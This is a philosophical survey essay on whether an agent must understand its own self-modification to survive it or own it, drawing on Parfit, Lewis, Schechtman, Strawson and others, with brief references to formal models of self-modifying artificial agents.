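# Self-knowledge and personal identity under self-modification

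## What the question asks: identity, agency and self-knowledge

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes, or has others make, to its own memory, character, goals, reasoning or standards of judgement. People do it slowly and indirectly, through practice, therapy or a new circle of friends. A computer program with access to its own code could do it in a single step. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether someone who changes enough is still the same person. The narrower question here concerns self-knowledge: does an agent have to understand how it is changing in order to survive the change, or for the change to be its own doing?

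### Four routes to one end state

Vera, an imaginary agent, campaigns for better prisons. Her brother went to prison when she was nineteen, and she vividly remembers the day he was sentenced. She is quick to anger. She wants prisoners to live decently, whatever it takes, and she judges possible changes in herself by whether they would be loyal to her brother. A second imaginary woman is calm and knows about the sentence only as one knows a date in history. She wants crime to fall, cares about prisons only as a means to that, and judges changes in herself by whether they make her more useful.

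In all four cases, Vera herself switches on a device in her skull that modifies her. The woman who exists afterward is the successor. This term means the agent that exists after a modification, without assuming that it is the same agent as before.

In the gradual and understood case, the device makes one small adjustment a week for ten years. Every Sunday Vera reads an account of the next adjustment, with a forecast of what she will feel and want afterwards. She checks last week's forecast against what she now feels and wants, and she can stop whenever she likes. In the gradual and not understood case, the adjustments are the same and come at the same pace, but Vera has told the device only to make her better at her work. She knows it is changing her but not how. Each step is too small for her to notice, and she always believes her current views are the ones she has always had.

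In the abrupt and understood case, Vera spends months studying what the device will do and writing down her reasons, and then the whole change happens in one night. The successor wakes, reads the notes, and can explain what is gone and why. In the abrupt and not understood case, Vera gives the device its vague instruction and goes to sleep, and the successor wakes with a new character and doesn't know what has changed.

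The four successors have the same memories, character, goals and standards, except for what each knows about the route it took and, in the gradual cases, ten years of ordinary life. This exception is unavoidable, because an agent that understands its past differs to that extent from one that does not.

### Being the same person

Vera's friends might well call the successor a different person, which could mean two things. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separates qualitative identity, which is exact likeness, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing at two times. He uses the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Similarly, someone who expects marriage to make her a different person expects to change qualitatively, not to stop existing.

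The persistence question is what makes some past or future being me, so that there is one thing and not two. The characterization question is what makes me the sort of person I am, that is, which traits, memories and commitments define me. Schechtman (2018) points out in *The Constitution of Selves* that an amnesiac and a confused adolescent can both ask "Who am I?" and mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Asking whether Baffles is still the person she was assumes that she still exists, whereas the persistence question is whether she does.

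An agent can answer the characterization question sincerely and still be wrong, because its self-model (its representation of itself, including what it has been and expects to become) can be false even when it is central to the agent's life. For example, a man who believes he is Napoleon may count being an emperor among the things that define him, though he has never been one.

Most philosophers who have written on persistence since the early twentieth century explain it in terms of a person's psychology. Their main rivals hold that a person persists as a body or a living organism. On that view, Vera survives all four cases because the device leaves the organism alive.

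The psychological answer uses two terms. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or still having a belief or trait. It comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, and it can link two times that share few direct links or none. The chain solves a logical problem. Suppose a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and in old age she remembers her law career but has forgotten her youth entirely. If direct memory were the test of identity, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student. This is impossible because identity is transitive. Continuity avoids the contradiction because overlapping memories connect the old woman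 to the student through the lawyer.

By Parfit's rough measure, connectedness is "strong" if the number of direct links over any one day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly everyone's life. In the gradual cases Vera passes that test every day for ten years, so continuity holds throughout, although most of the links that made her distinctive have gone. In the abrupt cases, whether continuity holds depends on how one counts the links that survive a single night. She keeps her language, her skills and thousands of ordinary beliefs, but loses the vivid memory, the temper and the aims, which she would have named first in describing herself.

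The cause of the links may matter too. On what Parfit calls the Narrow version of the psychological view, a radical change of character preserves continuity if it has a normal cause, and he counts deliberate change as normal. Unwanted change through direct tampering with the brain breaks continuity. Vera wanted to change but did so by tampering directly with her brain, so it is unclear whether her continuity survives on the Narrow version. Parfit himself preferred versions on which any reliable cause, or any cause at all, is enough.

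Perhaps survival is the wrong thing to care about. "What matters in survival" is the relation to a future being that justifies special concern for it, whether or not that relation is identity. The distinction between this relation and identity owes much to a puzzle about division. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of a woman's brain into two empty heads, and each recipient is psychologically continuous with her. She cannot be both recipients, because she is one person and they are two. A common answer is that she is neither and has ceased to exist. Yet it is hard to see why she should ask the surgeons to destroy one half so that she can survive as the other. Parfit concluded that she has reason to want a future being with the right psychological relation to her, whoever that being is. Someone who agrees could say that the successor is not Vera but that Vera still had every reason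 to save for the successor's old age.

### Two forms of the understanding requirement

The understanding requirement is the claim that an agent must understand how it is changing. It has two forms: the identity form holds that the agent must understand a change to survive it, and the agency form holds that the agent must understand a change for the change to be its own act.

The difference between these two forms is clear when the change is abrupt and not understood. On one verdict, the woman who wakes is Vera, with the same body and most of the same beliefs, but the change is not something Vera did. She pressed a switch, but she could not have intended what followed because she could not have described it, and it happened to her much as an illness might. On this verdict, the agency form is true and the identity form is false.

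The reverse position, that Vera acted but did not survive, is just as consistent. On this view, she chose for a reason to let the device remake her and carried out the choice herself, and she is responsible for the result just as someone who signs a contract without reading it is responsible for its terms. But nobody can survive a change to an outlook she has no grasp of, so Vera's life ended that night. The identity form is then true and the agency form is false. An agent can perform an act that she does not survive, as a soldier does when he blows up the bridge he is standing on.

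The agency form is of interest largely because of moral responsibility. In *Self made*, Cushing (2017) finds that otherwise different philosophers share the idea that a moral agent needs some core she has formed herself. Robert Kane, for instance, holds that only a self-formed will can be free. Cushing also calls the idea paradoxical, since it seems to require agents to create themselves. Self-modification is less extreme, because the agent already exists and shapes what comes next. The agency form is about whether the agent must do this knowingly.

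### What counts as understanding

People can understand a change in themselves before, during or after it, and understanding it at one time does not guarantee understanding it at another. Vera's months of study give her foresight, and the Sunday accounts let her follow the change as it happens. A patient who learns years later that a medicine altered her temper has only hindsight.

The theory of artificial agents gives an exact account of foresight. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action combines something it does to the world with a choice of the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. An "ignorant" agent, in the paper's terms, predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions. It therefore gives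 the same value to changing itself and to leaving itself alone, and may wreck itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts what the new policy will do and judges the outcome by its present goals. Foresight in this sense means correctly predicting the successor's conduct, and the agent can have it without any idea of what being the successor would be like, if it would be like anything.

Understanding also varies in detail. Vera's weekly accounts list particular changes. By contrast, the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-modifying program, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility by its current measure. It needs no other information about the new code.

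Feeling that one understands something is also different from understanding it accurately. Parfit describes a climber who loses consciousness in an accident. His companion later tells him what the companion had shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He may well have heard the shout, but his impression is not a memory, because it comes from the companion's story. Similarly, Vera's successor might vividly feel that she outgrew her anger through experience, when the device removed it overnight.

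Understanding how one may change does not amount to approving of the change. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who then asks for her consent as merely his later self. He understands, at least in outline, how he may change, and he does everything he can to keep that change from undoing his plan.

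### How deep a change goes

The mildest change is learning a fact. Few would call that self-modification, and Everitt and colleagues have a precise reason not to. A policy in their model covers every possible history, so a program whose habits shift with experience is still following the same policy. Editing a memory goes further because it alters the record from which the agent acts without any new experience. An agent's goals can also change, and Everitt and colleagues represent this as a change to its utility function, which assigns a number to each course of events. The line between changing goals and changing conduct is not sharp, because a suitable new goal can produce any change of policy. For example, the new utility function could give the highest value to obeying a new rule and zero to anything else.

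The deepest change is to the standard by which the agent judges changes. If Vera has lost only her temper, she can still ask whether losing it was loyal to her brother. But once she judges by usefulness, she approves of the change by a standard that the change itself gave her. Requiring an agent to understand a change might be plausible for changes this deep but silly for learning facts.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, distinguishes weak from strong self-modification mathematically, using three operators. *U* updates the system, *D* tells its parts apart, and *R* builds a self-representation out of those distinctions. If *U* and *D* commute (*UD* = *DU*), so that their order makes no difference, the system can change while the distinctions by which it describes itself stay the same. Self-modification is weak when some structure that serves as the criterion of identity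 commutes with all three operators. It is strong when the update fails to commute with every one of the projections that pick out the system's parts. Perrier considers systems that rewrite their evaluators, their self-models and the tests for recognising them as themselves, and concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to a frame, meaning a choice of what to treat as fixed.

The two definitions overlap. An update can scramble the parts within each half of a system but leave the division into halves unchanged, which makes it strong part by part and weak overall. Even a system that modifies itself thoroughly may therefore keep something constant, if only its coarse structure.

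### Six positions

One position, with roots in Locke and Parfit, is that causal psychological continuity is enough for survival, or for what matters in it, whether or not anyone understands the change. A stricter position, which draws on Schechtman, is that a person must be able to own her past through what Schechtman calls empathic access, which means remembering a past outlook from the inside and with some sympathy for it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel holds that a mind must grow slowly enough to follow its own growth. Others tie understanding to agency alone, so that an agent can survive a change it does not understand but cannot claim it as its own act. Some theorists of artificial agents treat stable goals and justified trust in the successor as central, and the agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) accordingly judges any change to its goals by its current goals. Another view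 is that a changing agent may set its own standard of sameness, so that whether the successor is the same agent depends partly on what the agent itself counts as staying the same.

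## The view that causal continuity is enough

On the view that runs from Locke to Parfit, the right causal links between earlier and later mental states are enough for a person to continue to exist. Vera survives the device, on this view, if enough of her successor's memories, beliefs, intentions and traits come from her own. Neither Vera nor her successor has to know how the earlier states led to the later ones. Like any account of survival that leaves out understanding, this view is incompatible with the identity form of the understanding requirement.

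### From consciousness to causes

Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, seems at first to support the understanding requirement. He defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and he held that a person extends back as far as her consciousness of past acts and thoughts. For him, "person" was a forensic term, used to decide who deserves praise or blame for what. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, connects the usual reading of Locke with an early critic, Thomas Reid, who thought that being conscious of a past experience could only mean remembering it. On this reading, Locke made survival depend on a kind of self-knowledge, since someone who remembers an act from the inside knows something about her own past.

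The claim that personal identity over time requires direct memory is false as it stands. Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had. Overlapping chains of memory solve this problem, but not an older one raised by Bishop Butler, who thought it self-evident that consciousness of personal identity presupposes that identity and so cannot constitute it. Suppose a woman sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at Hastings. We call this a delusion because she isn't William the Conqueror. Since we rely on who she is to decide whether she remembers, we can't use her memory to settle who she is.

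The standard answer uses a wider concept, quasi-memory. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends on it causally in the right kind of way. The experience need not have been her own. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, yet she now seems to remember seeing lightning strike a bell tower and a tugboat's funnel in Venice, which Paul did see. A few such quasi-memories don't make Jane the same person as Paul, because personal identity requires many overlapping quasi-memories from day to day, along with lasting beliefs, desires and traits.

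Jane's case shows the difference between a memory's causal link to an experience and knowledge of where the memory came from, which Locke did not distinguish. Jane has to know roughly where her new memories came from if she is to learn anything about Paul's day. But the causal link doesn't depend on this knowledge. If she seemed to remember a tune but couldn't tell whether she or Paul had heard it, the link to the original hearing would be just as real.

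Later versions depend even less on awareness. Nobody remembers anything while dreamlessly asleep, so a pure memory test absurdly implies that the sleeper in one's bed last night was someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the solution, which is to count any mental state that exists largely because of an earlier one. Most of a sleeper's beliefs last through the night by causing their own continuation, although she is aware of none of them. David Lewis takes a similar view in "Survival and Identity" (1976). In a passage that Schechtman quotes, he says that what he mostly wants in wanting survival is that his "mental life should flow on". He asks that successive mental states be linked by similarity and lawful causal dependence, and a person's states could be linked in both ways without her ever knowing it.

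### Ninety per cent at a time

Suppose that Vera starts with 10,000 direct links from one day to the next, and that each modification keeps 90 per cent of the links that reach it, with the losses falling evenly on old and new links. After one modification, 9,000 links reach back to the original Vera, and after two, 8,100. About 53 per cent remain after six modifications (0.9⁶), about 48 per cent, fewer than half, after seven (0.9⁷), and under 1 per cent after 44. Yet every successor has 90 per cent of the links to the one just before her, so the chain never breaks.

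Parfit sets the threshold at half the number of links in an ordinary life, not half the number this particular person had before the change. If the ordinary number is 10,000 links over a day, the threshold is 5,000 for everybody. Someone who started with 12,000 links would still meet it after eight steps, with about 5,170, but not after nine. Parfit doesn't claim the figure is exact, since connectedness is a matter of degree and nobody could plausibly define exactly how much is enough.

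Pace matters because the measure runs over days. At one modification a week, Vera takes seven weeks to drop below half of her direct links, and she never comes close to losing half in a single day. If she packs the same seven modifications into one afternoon, she ends the day with 48 per cent and the chain breaks, at least on a strict reading. But the measure treats a slow change the same whether somebody follows it closely or nobody notices it. Vera's device makes much smaller changes than these. It makes about 520 adjustments in ten years, and even if only half of her direct links last to the end, each adjustment removes about one link in 750.

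Lewis and Parfit disagree about whether the two ends of such a chain are one person. Lewis's test case was Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Book of Genesis. Lewis imagines that Methuselah's memories, opinions and character are gradually replaced, until periods far apart in his life have almost nothing mental in common. For Lewis, a person is a sum of brief stages, and every stage must stand to every other in the relation that matters. Methuselah's first and last stages do not, so Lewis finds many overlapping persons in the one long life and allows that being a person comes in degrees. Parfit's criterion needs only the unbroken chain, so it counts Methuselah as one person throughout. Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose distinctive links to their past reach back perhaps five hundred years. He thinks they would be immortal in one sense, but would do well to speak of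 what "an earlier self" did when the links have weakened. Vera after ten years of adjustments resembles Methuselah, though she has changed much faster. Lewis and Parfit would describe her differently, but neither description would depend on whether she had read her Sunday accounts.

### Changes that everyone survives

The plainest evidence for the causal view is that people survive growing up. A child of four does not know what she will want as an adult or how she will judge things. She can't follow the change while it happens, and as an adult she will remember almost nothing of being four. Yet hardly anyone concludes that she died along the way. A defender of the identity form could say that the adult gains the missing knowledge later, when she learns from parents and photographs how she developed. But plenty of adults never learn this, or get it wrong, and it would be odd if whether a person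 survived her childhood depended on whether she later learned about it.

Forgetting has the same structure on a smaller scale, since the chain of memory can run through days that a person no longer recalls. Parfit once took sleeping pills that wipe out the memory of the last half hour or so before sleep. He could still think and make decisions during that time, but he would not know about a decision the next day unless he had written it down. He once found a letter to himself under his razor and had no memory of writing it. He says that in some respects his relation to himself the next day was like a relation to another person. Still, nobody would say that he died in the night. Vera's notes to her successor, in the abrupt and understood case, are like this letter. They give the successor useful information, but the letter did not keep Parfit in existence, and it's hard to see why the notes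 should keep Vera in existence.

Forgetting and sleep are shallow changes, so someone could exclude them by restricting the requirement to deep ones. Childhood is harder to exclude because people acquire many of their goals and standards of judgement then.

### If a person is an animal

Philosophers who reject psychological accounts give the identity form no more support. Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism, and most of them say that an organism persists through some purely physical continuity. Their best-known argument starts from the claim that wherever there is a human person, there is also a human animal that appears to think. If a brain transplant would move the person but leave the animal behind, then the person and the animal are two things. There would then be two thinkers wherever we took there to be one, and neither could work out which it was. Animalists avoid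 this result by saying that the person is the animal. This implies that a transplant gives the recipient a new brain rather than giving the donor a new body, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that animalists generally admit how implausible this seems.

On the animalist view, each of us was once a foetus with no thoughts and could go on existing in a permanent vegetative state. Since an organism on this view can persist without a mind, it doesn't need a good account of its own changes to survive them.

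### Williams's surgeon and Parfit's reply

Bernard Williams used a related thought to object to the causal view in "The Self and the Future" (1970). In Parfit's simplified retelling, a callous surgeon tells a prisoner that he will be in pain throughout an operation. During the pain, one switch will erase the prisoner's memories, a second will make him believe he is Napoleon, with matching memories, and a third will give him Napoleon's character. None of this news seems to give the prisoner any reason to expect his pain to stop. So it seems that he will still be there at the end, in pain, even though nothing distinctive in his mind came from the man who went in.

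One might object that the prisoner would at least remember the last few moments of pain at each point, and that these memories form a short chain. But a moment of unconsciousness after the first switch would remove that chain, and he still seems to have as much reason to be afraid.

If Williams is right, a person can survive without psychological continuity, so a psychological account of survival is false. His case is an even stronger objection to the identity form, because the person survives with about as false a self-model as anyone could have. He doesn't know what has happened to him and would sincerely give his name as Napoleon.

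Parfit begins his reply by dividing the change into tiny steps. If the surgeon flips only one of the many switches, the prisoner loses a few memories and becomes a little more bad-tempered, but he surely survives. No further switch seems to kill him, so he seems to survive them all. This argument is suspect because it resembles the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although a single grain is not a heap. The same reasoning applies to bodies. Surgeons might replace 1 per cent of someone's cells with exact duplicates, or half of them, or all of them. Again no small step seems fatal, but the person whose cells have all been replaced has full psychological continuity and no physical continuity with the original.

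The Combined Spectrum is a series of cases that combine physical and psychological change. At the near end, nothing happens to Parfit. In the next case, surgeons replace a few of his cells with cells that are not duplicates. The person who wakes has most of his memories, a few that fit Greta Garbo's life, and a new enjoyment of acting. In later cases, the person who wakes is more like Garbo and less like Parfit, in both body and mind. At the far end, scientists destroy Parfit's brain and body and build a replica of Garbo at the age of thirty out of new matter.

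Nobody can say that Parfit survives every case in this range, because nothing connects him with the replica. There may be a sharp line somewhere, where changing a few more cells and one more trait means that he dies instead of waking up, but no evidence could show where it is. He finds that harder to believe than the alternative, which is that in the middle of the range "Will that be me?" has no answer. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and that some of its members restart years later under the same name and rules. Unless a rule covers the case, there is no fact about whether it is the same club beyond the facts about what the members did. This view is called reductionism about persons. It holds that identity over time consists in more particular facts about bodies and minds, which we can describe without first assuming who is who.

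To answer Williams this way is to deny that the man in agony must either be the prisoner or not be him. Williams found such a denial incredible when the agony might be one's own. Parfit admits that it is very hard to believe, but relies on the Combined Spectrum to show that the other options are worse.

Carrying out the operations wouldn't help. At some point in the range, there would be a first person who believed that she was not Parfit, but Parfit sees no reason to trust her, since who someone is "cannot be shown by who he thinks he is". This is a problem for one argument for the identity form, that a successor who can explain exactly how she came from Vera must be Vera, because a well-informed stranger could give the same explanation.

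### Whether the chain is worth caring about

A short formula shows how Parfit argues from the puzzle of division that identity is not what matters. Let *R* stand for psychological connectedness and continuity, *PI* for personal identity, and *U* for the condition that *R* holds with only one future person. On his view, *PI* = *R* + *U*. When someone divides, *R* holds with two future people, so *U* fails and she is identical to neither. But her relation to each of them is, in itself, just what it would have been if the other had never existed. The other's existence can hardly remove most of that relation's value, so nearly all the value must belong to *R*. Parfit likens someone who dreads division as death to a man who regards taking a drug that would double his years of life as death, the only difference being that in division the extra years run side by side.

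Lewis agreed about *R* but also wanted to keep the common belief that identity matters. According to *Lewis* (2001), an NYU course handout, he held that having what matters in survival comes to the same thing on either account. To fit cases of division, he says that two people existed all along and shared their stages until the operation, like two roads with a common stretch. Parfit objected in 1976 that division still counts against Lewis's view. Suppose that one of the two dies soon after the operation and the other lives for many years. The shared early stage stands in *R* to the long-lived one's later stages, so the short-lived one seems to have what matters without surviving. Lewis and Parfit disagree about identity, but neither includes understanding in *R*.

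How bad it is to lose links depends on which ones are lost, so Parfit calls it too crude to treat keeping 90 per cent of them as 90 per cent as good as surviving. If hypnosis rid him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and every memory of a wretched life, he might think himself better off. But if only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner gave his life meaning, losing both might be nearly as bad as death.

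Schechtman questions whether *R* is worth caring about, because she thinks the continuity theorists' version is too thin. It offers a causal chain of similar states, each confined to its own moment, but leaves out the felt connection with past and future. She suspects that this connection is what gives identity its importance, and her own alternative starts from it. She also doubts the picture of memory behind quasi-memory. Researchers now largely agree that remembering reconstructs an episode and rarely copies it. For example, a person may remember a colleague at a meeting the colleague missed, because she is nearly always there. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further and holds that a genuine memory need not contain any information laid down during the episode itself. If he is right, some ordinary memories lack the causal link that quasi-memory requires. That would make the links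 harder to count, but those that run through beliefs, intentions and character would remain.

Earlier critics were blunter. Henry Sidgwick asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, as Hume held, one part of the series should care more about another part than about any other series. Richard Swinburne claims that such continuity has no value in itself. Parfit once replied that nobody could act, plan or even think without links of memory and intention. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls this a bad reply, because Swinburne can agree and still say that only a deeper fact of identity gives anyone a reason for special concern. He also gives up an argument from our special concern for our children, who are not us, because a critic can ask what justifies that concern too. He concludes that one can defensibly claim or deny that *R* gives a reason for special concern, and he knows of no argument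 that refutes either side.

That is a weak defence of self-concern but a better reply to the understanding requirement. If reductionism is true, an ordinary night's sleep also preserves nothing deeper than *R*, so preserving only *R* is no special defect in Vera's survival. A critic who finds *R* worthless would still have to show that adding an accurate account of one's changes makes it worth more, and knowing why a future woman will want what she wants does not obviously give anyone a reason to dread her toothache.

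### The four cases

In both gradual cases the chain holds, so Vera survives whether or not she knows what the device has altered.

Understanding might still matter if the cause of continuity matters. When Vera gave the device its vague instruction, she wanted to be better at her work, but she did not explicitly want to lose her anger. The Narrow version of the psychological view, which rules out unwanted tampering, might therefore distinguish cases where the person understood the change from cases where she did not. Parfit rejects this version by analogy with artificial eyes. If they gave a blind man accurate visual experiences, they would be just as good as normal sight, even if someone refused to call it seeing. Similarly, he argues, an abnormal cause of continuity does no harm if the continuity is the same.

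On this view, Vera survives both abrupt cases or neither, except perhaps when the count is close. The woman who wakes is Vera if the links that last the night number at least half of those that last an ordinary day. If they number far fewer, she is not Vera, and close to the threshold there may be no answer. Understanding the change can raise the count slightly, because a Vera who has studied it passes on memories of studying and an intention that the night's work carries out. Those few links could decide a close case, but only by adding to the count. A mistaken theory of the device, firmly remembered, would add about as many links as a correct one.

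Fast and slow change differ less in what matters than the verdicts on identity suggest. All four successors have lost much the same distinctive links to the woman who switched on the device, and the gradual route's only advantage is continuity. How much that consoles Vera depends on what she thinks of the person at the end of it. She wants prisoners to live decently, whatever it takes, and none of the four will want that. She could reasonably dread all of them, including the one she understands best.

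## The view that a person must be able to own her past

Marya Schechtman has argued since the 1990s that a person's past is her own only if she takes it up from her own point of view, and that causal links between mental states are not enough. Schechtman has changed her mind about what this involves and what depends on it. At one stage she thought a person could not survive without taking up her past in this way. At other times she has connected it with what sort of person someone is, or with whether that person can live as a responsible agent.

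### A life that one can explain

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman proposed the narrative self-constitution view, which holds that human beings make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with netn.fi, she explains that most of the story stays unspoken but affects how a person sees and does things. People don't have to recite their lives to themselves or shape them like novels. When she sat down to answer the interviewer's questions, for example, she knew that she was a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, doing a certain kind of task, and this knowledge was part of what writing was like for her.

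The view was a reply to Parfit. Psychological continuity is the same sort of link repeated, and could in principle go on forever. A life, however, has a shape, which is why someone who dies young leaves it unfinished. Its events also differ in importance, sometimes only in hindsight, as when a stop for coffee leads to a marriage. Schechtman relies most on the fact that a reader must hold the points of view of the characters, the narrator and herself at once. In the same way, someone who lives her life as a narrative occupies her past and future points of view along with her present one. For Schechtman, this supplies the felt connection over time that a causal chain lacks.

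A person's story must meet two constraints. The articulation constraint requires her to be able to explain, at least when a particular point comes up, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. The reality constraint requires her story to fit the basic facts, such as where she was born and who her friends are, though she may disagree with others about what those facts mean.

Schechtman illustrates the articulation constraint with a man whose behaviour shows a hostility towards his brother that he has never noticed. She counts the hostility as part of his story, but as less fully his than the parts he could explain. The constraint resembles the understanding requirement, but it concerns the man's character rather than whether he continues to exist. Survival is at stake only in the extreme case of a human being with no story at all, who would not be a person in Schechtman's sense. She used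 "person" as Locke did, for a being that can think of itself as continuing and answer for what it does.

In *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) object that the hostility may be central to who the man is even if he doesn't know about it, but that he lacks autonomy with respect to it because he can't reflect on a motive he hasn't noticed. Their main case is Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, who at her worst believed she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. The reality constraint rightly keeps the killings out of her story, but her having such delusions belongs in it, and she could manage her illness only once she accepted it as part of herself. Mackenzie and Poltera conclude that even a fragmentary self-narrative can be enough for identity, but that autonomy requires more. If they are right, the self-knowledge in the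 articulation constraint supports the agency form of the understanding requirement, not the identity form.

### Sympathy for an earlier outlook

Someone could meet both constraints and still feel disconnected from her past. For example, a woman might be able to give a full and accurate account of her twenties, when she lived for the theatre. She remembers the rehearsals and knows why she gave them up, but the excitement is as remote to her as a stranger's hobby. Schechtman (2001) argued in *Empathic access* that continuity and narrative theories both overlook what is missing in such a case. Harrelson (2016), in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge*, quotes her definition of empathic access as a kind of "affective remembering of the past, together with its behavioral implications". With empathic access, the old feelings come back in memory and still have some influence on what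 the person does.

Here Schechtman was asking which psychological changes a person can survive, and Mackenzie and Poltera take her to make empathic access a necessary condition of surviving. Of all her positions, this one comes closest to the identity form of the understanding requirement, but it is a different claim because empathic access is not knowledge of how one has changed. The former actress knows how she has changed but lacks empathic access. Her sister might still feel the old thrill whenever she passes a theatre, yet have no idea why she stopped acting.

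Goldie (2011), in *Empathy with One's Past*, rejects the condition, partly because it would rule out profound personal progress through radical change. A man who enjoyed bullying as a boy may now find it hateful. The more completely he reforms, the less sympathy he has for the boy, and so, on this view, the less claim he has to be the same person. Nobody could then become thoroughly better, only be replaced by a better person. But we give the man credit for having changed, which would make no sense if he had just come into existence.

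A defender of the view could require less sympathy. Perhaps the man need only understand, from the inside, what the boy got out of bullying. That would leave room for reform, but a novelist can understand an invented murderer in the same way. Harrelson points out that people feel this sort of solidarity with other people, and even with pasts that never happened. The weaker condition might still be necessary for survival without being sufficient, but a defender would need a reason to accept it other than that it avoids Goldie's objection.

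Goldie also doubts that empathy with one's past has to work like empathy with another person, which involves both the other person's feeling and one's own response to it. He thinks that present attitudes can enter into the memory itself. Someone who remembers boasting at a dinner may remember the boast as foolish, rather than first recalling that he felt witty and then wincing. If memory often works like this, it is unclear why survival should depend on recovering the old outlook unchanged.

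Sympathy can also return. A woman may despise her youthful religious faith at forty and feel tender towards it at sixty-five, without having returned to it. If empathic access were strictly necessary for survival, the woman of forty would not be the same person as the young believer, but the woman of sixty-five would be. It is much more plausible that she is the same person throughout and that her feelings about her youth have changed.

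### People who feel no connection with their past

Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, rejects two claims that often go together. The psychological claim is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories. The ethical claim is that a good life or full personhood requires them to do so. He offers himself as a counterexample.

Strawson calls himself relatively "Episodic". An Episodic person has little or no sense that her present self was there in the further past or will be there in the further future, while a "Diachronic" person does have that sense. Neither ignorance of the past nor poor memory explains the difference. Strawson knows the facts of his past and remembers some of it from the inside, including the sight of the water rushing up at him as he fell out of a boat. He has no doubt that he was the human being who fell in, but when he thinks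 of himself as an inner subject, he doesn't feel that this subject was there. In the 2008 reprint of the essay, he adds the example of John Updike, who had a powerful memory yet described a persistent feeling that he was only just beginning.

Defenders of narrative suspect that such a life must be shallow. Strawson replies that the past can shape someone without her dwelling on it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing even when she recalls none of them. An Episodic woman might therefore be shaped by her past and know in detail how she has changed, yet still not feel that the past is hers. According to Harrelson, Strawson concludes that the strong form of Schechtman's view implies that he himself is not really a person. This implication is hard to accept, and it counts heavily against requiring a person to feel connected to her past.

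Mackenzie and Poltera answer that Saks's psychotic episodes show what Episodic life is like. Her sense of past and future broke down, her sights and thoughts became disconnected, and she suffered terribly. But her case is a poor test of Strawson's claim, since his Episodic people can make plans, keep promises and say what happened to them last year. Mackenzie and Poltera's stronger argument is that these abilities require some sense of oneself over time. This makes it hard to take literally Strawson's remark that some Episodics experience the self as lasting about a second. But the argument doesn't show that a person who feels detached from her youth is ill, and Harrelson reports that psychologists have since confirmed that such people exist.

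*Stories and Selves* (2024) says that stories help people grasp a series of events as a whole and give them templates for action, but it criticizes the further step of defining selves by the lives they live.

Schechtman replied to Strawson in 2007 by separating persons from selves, a distinction that Mackenzie and Poltera set out. To be a person, someone must recognise that she continues over time, that her past affects her present rights and responsibilities, and that her past and present will affect her future. She need not feel anything for her past. Empathic access is required only for being the same self, meaning the subject whose experiences feel like one's own. One person may have several selves in succession. On this view, Strawson counts as a person, and the reformed bully is the same person as the boy he was, but not the same self. This answers Goldie's objection, but only because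 Schechtman no longer treated empathic access as necessary for a person to survive.

She still thought it better for the two stories to coincide, since the present self inherits debts and promises whether or not it feels connected with whoever made them. She also allowed that part of a self can lie dormant, which better describes the woman who recovers some tenderness for her old faith. Mackenzie and Poltera think that dormant and overlapping selves undermine the distinction. They argue that people are often at odds with themselves at a single time, so a lack of sympathy can't mark where one self stops and another begins.

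### Babies, dementia and homeowners

Even the 2007 account of persons leaves out a newborn baby, who recognises nothing about her rights or her future. The philosopher Eric Olson had already used this kind of case against the whole tradition descended from Locke. He argued that becoming a person in Locke's sense is like becoming a homeowner, in that an existing human being gains a new status and no new being comes into existence. A child gradually learns to reason and reflect, and may lose those abilities in old age, but seems to be one being throughout. So an account of those abilities does not explain what it takes for that being to go on existing.

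In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman distinguishes the "moral self", which is Locke's person, from the "basic person". As she explains in the netn.fi interview, only the moral self needs to be able to understand its life as a narrative. Basic persons come first, and we persist as basic persons. Babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease are basic persons too. Dementia can reduce moral selfhood, which comes in degrees, without making anyone less of a basic person.

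Schechtman holds that basic persons are biological, psychological and social beings, and she does not accept Olson's conclusion that we are simply organisms. For her, people's place among others is as much part of what they are as their metabolism. Adults sing and talk to a baby as someone at the start of a life story, long before the baby could tell one. When a person develops dementia, relatives use her history to decide what to do for her. Schechtman still describes the shape of such a life as a narrative, though she has wavered over whether that is the best word. At times she has thought a sonata would serve as well, since it too is a whole that unfolds over time.

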